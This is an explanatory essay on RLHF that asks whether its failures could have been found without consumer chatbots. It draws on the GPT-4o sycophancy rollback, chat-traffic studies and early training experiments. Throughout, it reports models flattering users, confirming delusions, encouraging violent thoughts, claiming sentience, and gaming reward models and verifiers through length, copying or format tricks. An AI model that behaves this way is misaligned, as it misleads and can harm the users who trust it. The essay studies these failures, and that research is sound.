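# Could the failures of RLHF have been learned without consumer chatbots?

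## What is RLHF, how does it fail, and what would count as learning this without a consumer product?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers established the modern form of the method in 2017 on simulated control problems and applied it to text soon after. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, the chatbot through which most people first encountered it.

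Models trained with RLHF tend to flatter their users, state errors with confidence, and learn habits that raise their reward score without helping anyone. Many people first saw these failures in consumer chatbots, so some argue that we learned about them by selling chatbots to the public. Whether that is right depends on where in training each failure starts and what evidence could have exposed it earlier.

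### The procedure

RLHF builds on a model that developers have already trained to predict the next word of web text. Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows what a raw model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, produces when prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output gives the right name, followed by fragments about the governor of Florida and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has gone through RLHF and related training, gives two tidy sentences and stops. Developers usually first fine-tune the raw model on written examples of good responses, which partly teaches it to answer this way, and then apply RLHF.

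The next step is to sample several answers to the same prompt and have a rater, a person paid for the task, judge them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had raters choose the best of four answers, because people in early trials had been inconsistent when giving answers absolute scores.

From these choices the developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). In the common version, the Bradley–Terry model, only the gap between two scores matters. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is

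1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

so a gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time.

Last comes the reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, which is the average score of π's answers to prompts from the training set. KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers that π produces, so it is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as π comes to favour answers that π₀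 would seldom give. λ is the penalty per unit of drift, which the developers choose.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model is useful because the reward model learned from text similar to that model's output, and its scores mean little for very different text. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their raters were judging style.

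A made-up example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose a user states a popular myth as fact and asks for more about it, and the model has only two possible answers. Answer A goes along with the myth, and answer B corrects the user. The starting model gives A 20 percent of the time. The raters tend to prefer A, so the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. Without training, the expected reward is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and the drift is zero. A model that always gave A would have a reward of 2, but its drift would be log(1 / 0.2), or about 1.61. At λ = 1 its total would be 2 − 1.61 = 0.39, which is worse than not training. The best policy gives A about 40 percent of the time, for a total of 1.30. If the developers halve λ, the best policy gives A 65 percent of the time, and at λ = 0.25 it gives A 93 percent of the time.

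These numbers come from a known solution to the objective, in which the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this solution to show that, for a given prompt, training makes a bad behaviour more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average of e^(r/λ) than the answers that don't. When training is gentle (large λ), this amounts to comparing plain average scores. When training is strong, a few answers with very high scores can dominate the average and even reverse the direction of the change. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had given answer A only once in a thousand times, training at λ = 0.25 would have raised the rate to about 5 percent, compared with 93 percent for the model in the example.

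In this example, the raters gave their honest preference, the reward model captured it, and the optimisation worked as intended, producing a model that mostly confirms a myth.

### Where the failures start

By 2023, research and product teams knew about many of RLHF's shortcomings, but little public work had organized them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) provided a classification that is still useful. It sorts the problems by where they arise in the procedure: the human feedback, the reward model, or the trained model itself. It also separates problems that better practice could address within RLHF from fundamental ones, which only a method other than RLHF could overcome.

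RLHF can fail because human raters can prefer the wrong answer in good faith. If they like to see their own views confirmed, agreement earns reward, and training yields sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Raters can also miss errors. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which human evaluators with unlimited time overlooked more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. If raters cannot see an error, an answer containing it can score as well as a correct one, and better if it is worded more confidently. The same problem can occur without language. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) described a robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object in three dimensions from the judgments of raters who saw only a flat rendering. The hand learned to move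 between the raters' viewpoint and the object, because they could not distinguish this from grasping it.

Even careful raters lose information when they can only choose between two answers. In an example from the same survey, evaluators always recognise answers of type A as worth 1. Answers of type B are worth 10, but evaluators recognise this only 40 percent of the time and otherwise judge them worthless. The evaluators therefore value B at 4 on average, yet A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the data favour A. Raters also disagree with each other and with researchers. Three of the early RLHF projects on language models reported agreement rates of 63 to 77 percent, among raters or between raters and researchers. The usual reward model treats disagreement as noise, and in practice it ends up favouring what the majority prefers.

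A reward model can also go wrong when every comparison is right, because many different scoring rules fit the same comparisons. For example, Lambert describes early RLHF systems whose answers grew longer for only marginal gains in preference rankings. Perhaps raters liked thoroughness, and length was the easiest sign of it for a model to learn. Training hard on a flawed reward model leads to overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score measures the wrong thing. One of his examples is a model that repeats rare words because the reward model happens to score them highly. Such behaviour is called reward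 hacking, which means gaining reward in a way the designers did not intend. Lambert thinks overoptimization is unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is always a learned stand-in for what people want, and Casper and colleagues likewise class reward hacking as a fundamental problem.

The remaining failures appear when the model receives inputs unlike those it trained on. A reward can be correct on every training prompt and still leave the model's behaviour on other prompts undetermined. Some people exploit this deliberately with jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, but ordinary users run into it too. Some chat models in 2023 refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) because the request contained the word "kill". Lambert warns against blaming these refusals on RLHF itself. The developers' guidelines for the training data set the balance between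 caution and usefulness, and the standing instructions they attached to the released product also contributed.

His warning applies more widely, because one symptom can have several causes. Raters may reward confident errors because the confidence fools them. But Casper and colleagues point out that if confident phrasing and correct answers go together in the starting model's output, the reward model can learn that confidence is good, and training will reinforce it even if no rater is deceived. The cause of sycophancy is also hard to isolate. Models show some of it before any RLHF, and in 2023 the survey described the extent to which RLHF causes it as unclear. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation can amplify a tilt towards agreement but cannot create one, so the tilt must come from the learned reward and, behind it, the raters' preferences. In their experiments, which included deliberately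 biased preference data, such tilts were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their mathematics describes an idealised optimum that real training only approximates, so their argument depends a good deal on the experiments.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Many of the reward-hacking results that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is easy to confuse with RLHF. It keeps the training loop of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In Lambert's example, a model asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 gets a reward of 1 if the program extracts 77 from its answer, and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of tests that the submitted program must pass.

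Models can exploit checks of this kind too. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes two exploits that appeared when models were trained on multiple-choice medical questions and rewarded for correct answers in a prescribed format. Models gave the answer early, without detailed reasoning, or put their reasoning outside the part of the response reserved for it. By 2026 there was a small literature on the subject, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, cites a paper titled *LLMs gaming verifiers*. This work is in tension with Lambert's view that models trained on checkable tasks are robust to overoptimization. Many developers seem to share his view, since they have dropped the drift penalty from such training. Lambert and these papers may both be right, but about different checks, since the sum of the primes below 20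 is much harder to fake than a pass on a thin set of software tests.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish a program that rewards wrong answers because somebody specified it badly from a reward model that favours agreement because it reproduces a pattern in what people preferred. This is the distinction that matters for the question of consumer products. Researchers can study a model that games a test to learn about strong optimisation against an imperfect check, but not to learn whether people enjoy flattery, and they don't need customers to catch the gaming. Counting these results as discoveries about RLHF would inflate the record of laboratory research with cases that laboratories were always going to manage alone.

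The effects of training on checkable problems and training on preferences are hard to separate in released models, because developers mix the two. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences. An outsider who sees R1 misbehave cannot easily tell which one caused it.

### Ways to learn without a mass market

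A mass-market chat assistant is a chatbot open to the general public at large scale. Research-only access covers every way of studying a model without offering it to the public as a product, and there are six main routes:

- Training experiments: researchers train models themselves, with paid raters or published comparisons, and change one ingredient at a time.
- Simulated users and recruited participants: a second model plays the customer, or people hold conversations that the researchers have arranged.
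- Red teams: a developer engages people to provoke the model into failing.
- Limited releases and structured access: a small group gets the model early, or outsiders use it through a controlled interface, with rights that the developer sets, and never hold the model itself.
- Internal deployment: the developer's own staff use the model for real work, whether or not a release ever follows.
- Public chat data: researchers study published collections of real conversations.

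The line between research and consumer products is blurry. A company that sells access to its model to software firms has a product, though the general public may never see it. Published conversations often come from people using a consumer chatbot. Such cases count as research only to the extent that the same study could have been done without a mass-market launch.

The case for the mass market starts from an assumption in RLHF that Lambert describes, that raters' judgements in a controlled setting mirror what users want. Raters follow instructions and work through a stack of comparisons, whereas users have a purpose and often a stake in the answer. Users also leave evidence that raters don't, such as asking for the answer again, closing the tab or typing something angry. Their conversations are longer too. Long conversations are expensive to collect and judge, so datasets built on a budget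 have fewer of them, and Casper and colleagues therefore expect RLHF to work less well in long conversations. So production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a released model, quite plausibly contains failures that no rater's queue would. But Casper and colleagues caution that feedback from product users, though it costs a company little, can be biased or even poisoned by people who want to corrupt the model. User feedback can also miss errors, because a user who is pleased with a wrong answer reports a good experience.

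Any route, the mass market included, can answer some questions about a failure and be useless for others. Four are worth asking of each.

1. Does the failure exist?
2. How common is it?
3. What in the training causes it?
4. Does a fix work?

The existence of a failure is the easiest thing to establish, because one reproducible example is enough. Many attacks on a model require only a text interface.

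Measuring prevalence, the share of conversations or answers in which the failure occurs, requires a sample that resembles real use. Nobody could have measured how often a consumer chatbot flatters its customers without a consumer chatbot, so it would be unfair to count that against research. The fair test is whether researchers could have estimated the rate beforehand, closely enough for a developer to act on it.

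Finding a cause requires comparing models that differ in only one respect, which generally means controlling their training. No amount of traffic from a single released model can provide this comparison. Shapira and colleagues complain that the earlier evidence on RLHF and sycophancy was mostly observational and did not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation algorithm.

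To test a fix, researchers have to measure both the failure and whatever the fix might damage, before and after applying it. A fix within RLHF can at most reduce the problems that Casper and colleagues call fundamental.

### Why the dates matter

Once a failure has been in the news, researchers know what to look for and have examples to copy. A laboratory that reproduces it afterwards shows that laboratory methods can detect it, but not that anyone would have thought to look. So a finding counts for the research route if it was published before the corresponding product failure, but not if the product prompted it. A study of flattery from the months after April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious for it, must meet a stricter standard than one from 2021. Likewise, a failure described in print before the public encountered it was not discovered through the product, even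 if many people first heard of it that way.

Ziegler and colleagues documented a failure of RLHF in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They used 60,000 human comparisons to train a model to summarise articles, and it became what they called a "smart copier", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Raters preferred its summaries to reference summaries written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some raters may have used it as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Ziegler and colleagues warn that testing a model on the same pool of raters who trained it is "perilous", since a good result does not show that the raters' judgements capture what matters. This is the central worry about RLHF, and they reached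 it with a contractor's raters and a model of 774 million parameters. The paper is strong evidence that the failure exists and gives a plausible account of its cause, but it could not measure how common the failure was among users, because the model had none.

Other cases are harder to classify. Casper and colleagues credit Perez and colleagues with showing sycophancy in language models in 2022, but ChatGPT appeared in November of that year, so the year alone doesn't show which came first. Sycophancy was already known when Shapira and colleagues published their 2026 paper, which cites OpenAI's own accounts of how its product went wrong. But their derivation of its cause uses no customer conversations, and the objective they analyse was in Ziegler and colleagues' paper seven years earlier. Somebody could therefore have worked out the cause before consumer chatbots existed, though this is weaker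 evidence for the research route than if somebody had done so.

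## What did mass-market chat assistants show about RLHF's failures?

The best-documented failure of RLHF in a consumer product was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling it out on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it made the model flatter users. In a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. OpenAI was candid in it about its mistakes, but the post-mortem is still the company's own account, and OpenAI called its diagnosis of the cause an early one.

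### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them into a single model. The reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the developers choose how much each counts. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

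Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Shapira and colleagues use a solution to the RLHF objective that shows how this can happen. In a made-up case, a model starts out giving a flattering answer and a frank answer equally often, the drift penalty λ is 0.2, and the frank answer scores one point higher. After training, the model flatters 0.7 percent of the time. If one change shifts the scores by 0.4 points in favour of flattery, the rate rises to about 5 percent, which a tester could easily overlook. Two such changes raise it to 27 percent, and three raise it to 73 percent.

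It is unknown whether GPT-4o went wrong in this way, because the post-mortem reports no experiment that removes the changes one at a time. It is also unclear whether the thumbs signal was new. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used this data before, despite collecting it for years (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*), but the company's first statement describes such signals as an ordinary part of its training.

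Before release, the update generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with everyone else's. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

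None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about a change in tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on its favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model.

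The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, gives a harsher account. According to the passages in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B testing showed that users kept coming back. Lambert, writing on Interconnects AI, makes the decision easier to understand from the inside. Lambert estimates that such a review produces hundreds of signals, and says that odd-feeling models are common during development, so relying on somebody's sense that one is wrong feels risky.

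The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

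### What public use added to the A/B test

OpenAI never published how often the updated model flattered users. Public complaints are weak evidence that it did so often, because a failure affecting one user in 100,000 would still have reached 5,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, enough to produce many news reports. The testers' reactions are better evidence, because the testers were few and saw a limited number of answers, yet some of them noticed a difference. That would be very unlikely if the update had made only one answer in 100,000 worse. OpenAI also described the problem as a shift in the model's default personality. The failure was almost certainly common, so producing an example did not require a mass market.

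The A/B test had already put the model in front of real customers. The full launch added public descriptions of its answers in users' own words. Willison highlighted a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had called a literal "shit on a stick" business idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. Such posts are valuable partly because strangers read them and see at once that the praise is absurd. OpenAI's buttons recorded only the opinion of the person being praised, who may well press thumbs-up.

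Users have other ways to detect sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects comments from people who checked ChatGPT's answers against other chatbots, search results or books, noticed that the answer changed with the framing of the question, or pretended to be somebody else and asked again. A researcher could run all these tests without customers. People who simply use the chatbot are worse at detecting sycophancy. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* reports on a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which more than 2,400 participants talked to sycophantic and non-sycophantic models and rated both as objective equally often.

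The launch also put public pressure on OpenAI. Willison heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem, and a company is more likely to act against its own metrics when reporters are asking questions. OpenAI does not say how much the outcry mattered compared with its internal monitoring, so the size of this effect is a guess. Any effect was on the company's willingness to act on a failure that researchers had already described. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) within days of the rollback called sycophancy an industry-wide concern and cited research on how hard it is to remove. A 2024 study had already used simulated users to examine training on user approval.

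ChatGPT's users had also given OpenAI earlier signs of a problem. The Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces one of the first to March 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. But OpenAI's release process had no way to take such evidence into account, and the April update still went out a month later without a sycophancy test.

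The episode showed, more convincingly than a laboratory could have, that a sycophantic model can do well on a major developer's ordinary measures of user satisfaction. OpenAI has since promised to treat sycophancy as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, to test for it before release, and in some cases to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback. None of these steps requires a release to the general public. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, the consumer product also helped cause the problem it revealed, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from ChatGPT users.

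### How many conversations it takes to see a rare failure

Scale matters much more for rare failures. Suppose that a failure occurs in a share p of conversations. A conversation chosen at random is free of it with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, n of them are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 conversations, and about a 95 percent chance in 300,000. In general, if a failure occurs at rate p, it takes about 3/p conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. By the same arithmetic, if a test of 10,000 conversations finds no failures, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which is 30,000 failures a day for a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day. That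 chatbot holds 300,000 conversations in under five minutes, a rate no team of testers could match.

A common failure can be found by reading very few answers. If one in ten GPT-4o answers was flattering, there would have been an 88 percent chance of finding at least one flattering answer in a sample of 20.

The formula assumes that the conversations resemble real use. Three hundred thousand coding questions will not show how a model treats someone going through a divorce. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but they tend to cluster in a few users, so conversations from many people are better than the same number from a few.

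The formula also assumes that somebody recognises the failure. If the person or program reading the conversations catches only a share q of the failures, p becomes p × q, so a reader who catches one in ten needs ten times as many conversations. In OpenAI's A/B test, q was close to zero because the metrics could register flattery only as satisfaction, and adding more users would only have made the company more confident that they liked the model.

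OpenAI also had difficulty detecting more serious failures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. So although OpenAI ran the service, it did not see how often disturbing conversations were happening.

Looking for rare events also produces false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. If one message in 10,000 is a true case, a million messages contain 100 true cases. The classifier finds 99 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless messages, so only about one flagged message in a hundred is a true case. Any published rate for a very rare event therefore depends heavily on how well it was corrected for such errors.

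### What the companies found in private conversations

In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users show signs of serious distress. The table gives these estimates, and its last column applies the 3/p rule to them.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users to observe for a week for a 95% chance of seeing one |
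|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 4,300 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes any suicidal thoughts) | about 2,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 2,000 |

With 800 million weekly users, a figure circulating at the time, these shares come to roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups, with some overlap between groups. But a few thousand typical users would have been enough to show that such conversations happen. ChatGPT's full traffic was useful for estimating the rates, though OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the figures significantly.

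The percentages measure how many people were in distress, not how often ChatGPT answered them badly. Some would have been in the same state without a chatbot, and OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society. The company did not publish the rate of bad answers in ordinary traffic, only an estimate that an update of 3 October had reduced it by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the category. None of this shows that RLHF caused the distress or the bad answers, because OpenAI compared two versions of a finished model.

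The figures are more informative about fixes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives automated scores on test cases chosen because earlier models handled them poorly. The August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 27 percent of the mental health cases and 51 percent of those on emotional reliance. The October version scored 93 and 98 percent. Neither test existed when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran them on it afterwards. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers, and agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The different baselines can explain the gap between the clinicians' results and the automated scores, but the gap is still a reason not to take those scores at face value.

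Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, has published a more detailed study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

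Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, sometimes followed by steps such as ending a relationship. The usual mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which a user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. Outright fabrication was uncommon. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

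By the 3/p rule, about 4,000 representative conversations would probably have included a severe case of distorted belief. But a sample of that size would contain only three on average, too few to show which subjects are dangerous or whether a new model is better. The full sample should have contained more than 1,100 severe cases. Mass use has a real advantage here, although the results are less precise than the sample size suggests. The grading model came within one severity level of human graders more than 95 percent of the time, but when severe cases are this rare, grading a few moderate ones one level too high can raise the rate considerably. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise.

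Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy directly. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these, in 25 percent of those about relationships and in 38 percent of those about spirituality. A small sample would have been enough to discover failures this common, since ten randomly chosen conversations about relationships would have had a 94 percent chance of including one. The large sample did reveal that people pushed back against Claude more often on relationships than on other subjects, and that the rate of sycophancy was 18 percent when they pushed back and 9 percent when they did not.

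Anthropic turned these patterns into synthetic training scenarios. It then had new models continue real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which older models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. But the two models differed in many other ways, and Anthropic does not say how much the new training contributed. It suspects that Claude gives in because its training makes it helpful and empathetic, which is plausible, but the study did not test this.

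### Whether users' approval is the cause

User ratings are the closest link between these conversations and RLHF, because a developer can train on them. Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. It was also above average when the user had apparently come to believe something false. It was below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own.

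This supports OpenAI's suspicion that thumbs data can reward the wrong behaviour. But the ratings covered whole conversations and users saw no alternatives, so the data does not show that they preferred the bad answers to better ones. In the same data, the share of problematic conversations rose during 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. But the rise was gradual, and users may also have changed or become more willing to confide in Claude, so Sharma and colleagues could not attribute the rise to any one cause.

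User traffic could not show what training would reward, so they ran an experiment. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models (another name for a reward model) to pick the best. Picking from more answers imitates stronger training, but the share of disempowering answers changed little as the number of answers grew. So this reward model neither encouraged the behaviour, as raw user approval seemed to, nor discouraged it. That resembles OpenAI's account, in which a primary reward limited sycophancy until user feedback diluted that reward's influence. The resemblance is only suggestive because the prompts were artificial and the grader was noisy.

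Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared the preferences of users and paid raters more directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They analysed two collections of judgements from recruited people, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and one of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For each collection, they calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of the preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right.

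When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, however, the difference was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's voters, 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and slightly negative in Community Alignment. This is some of the best evidence that real users reward flattery that paid raters would not. But the datasets also differ in their questions and models, so the voters may not explain the whole gap. The evidence came from a public comparison site, without access to any company's private traffic.

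Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the general explanation for flattery, that human feedback teaches it to models because people like agreement, is weaker than many assume. They may be discounting it too quickly, because on Shapira and colleagues' account, strong training could greatly amplify a preference of 8 or 10 points.

Some of the sycophancy in products also arises after training. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The Meta group tested a similar effect with invented users. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The models' training was the same with and without the profile, so an increase in flattery after a company introduces memory does not necessarily mean that RLHF has gone wrong.

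### Harm that builds up over long use

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from one to the next. Some of the worst harm develops over thousands of messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in all. Some of these people volunteered through a survey, and others came through a support group. The team developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, had a language model apply them, and checked a sample of 560 by hand.

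More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy, and 21 percent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after expressions of romantic interest or friendship, which often appeared close to claims of sentience. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

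These numbers are not rates for the public, since the researchers sought out people who had been harmed and excluded chat histories without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatbots are just as sycophantic with contented long-term users. The data don't separate the effects of RLHF from those of the product's design or the user's state of mind. Delusional conversations may be long because flattery keeps people talking, or because people with delusions have more to say.

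The chat histories do show how a delusional spiral unfolds. This would have been very hard to learn without people who used chatbots for their own reasons, because no ethics board would let researchers encourage a delusion for months to see what happens. But researchers did not need a company's cooperation, because users or their families handed over the records.

A trial can study milder effects. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, combined an analysis of ChatGPT's traffic with a 28-day randomised experiment. In both, the heaviest users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported socialising less. The experiment randomised which model people used and their instructions for using it, but not how long they talked. People who were lonely at the start also fared worse, so heavy use may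 be partly a symptom of loneliness. The traffic analysis also found a small group of very heavy users whose conversations often contained emotional cues, a group that a modest trial can easily miss.

Safeguards can also become less reliable in long conversations. Bing's chatbot was already notorious for behaving erratically in them in early 2023. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was strengthening its safeguards to keep them reliable in long conversations. It was also studying how to carry them over from one conversation to the next, for instance when somebody mentions suicide in one chat and later starts another. By October 2025 it had built a set of difficult long conversations based on real situations, and it estimated that its latest models behaved reliably in over 95 percent of cases.

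Outsiders have since built their own test from the records of harmed users. *DelusionEval* (2026) divided the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals into 589 conversation histories and measured whether current chatbots, given each history, responded with behaviours like those in the original conversations. The chatbots still did. Any laboratory with such histories can now check a model for these behaviours before releasing it. But the user's side of each history is fixed, so the test cannot show whether a better answer would have led the person out of the delusion.

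## What can training experiments with paid raters and open models show?

In its post-mortem on GPT-4o, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes without showing what each one contributed. Training experiments can separate such effects because researchers can change one factor at a time, such as the size of the reward model or the strength of the optimisation. Researchers can also choose tasks with known answers, which lets them distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones that raters like.

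OpenAI ran some of the most important early experiments. Before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, its researchers had published evidence that raters took shortcuts, reward models favoured longer text, and summaries got worse as their scores rose.

### Early experiments on summaries

The "smart copiers" that Ziegler and colleagues trained copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time when summarising news articles and 71 percent of the time when summarising Reddit posts. The team also trained versions on human-written summaries before RLHF. These copied less often, 30 percent of the time for news and 6 percent for Reddit, but their summaries were less accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model by hand and found that 29 of the copier's were accurate, compared with 20 from the version trained first on human summaries. For Reddit posts, the counts were 26 and 11.

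The original model also sometimes copied, and its copied summaries were accurate, so training probably reinforced a behavior it already had. Raters who judged summaries mainly by whether they were copied were hard to catch, because the team was collecting judgements while the model trained. By the time anyone identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have been trained on their choices.

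In another experiment, the same team wanted a model to continue passages from books in a happy tone, and told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The model learned to continue every passage, however innocent, with sexually explicit material. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt the training, much as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to stop the assembly line. The failure came from a software bug rather than anyone's preferences, but it showed researchers, without a public release, that a model can learn behaviour that raters were told to penalise and remain fluent.

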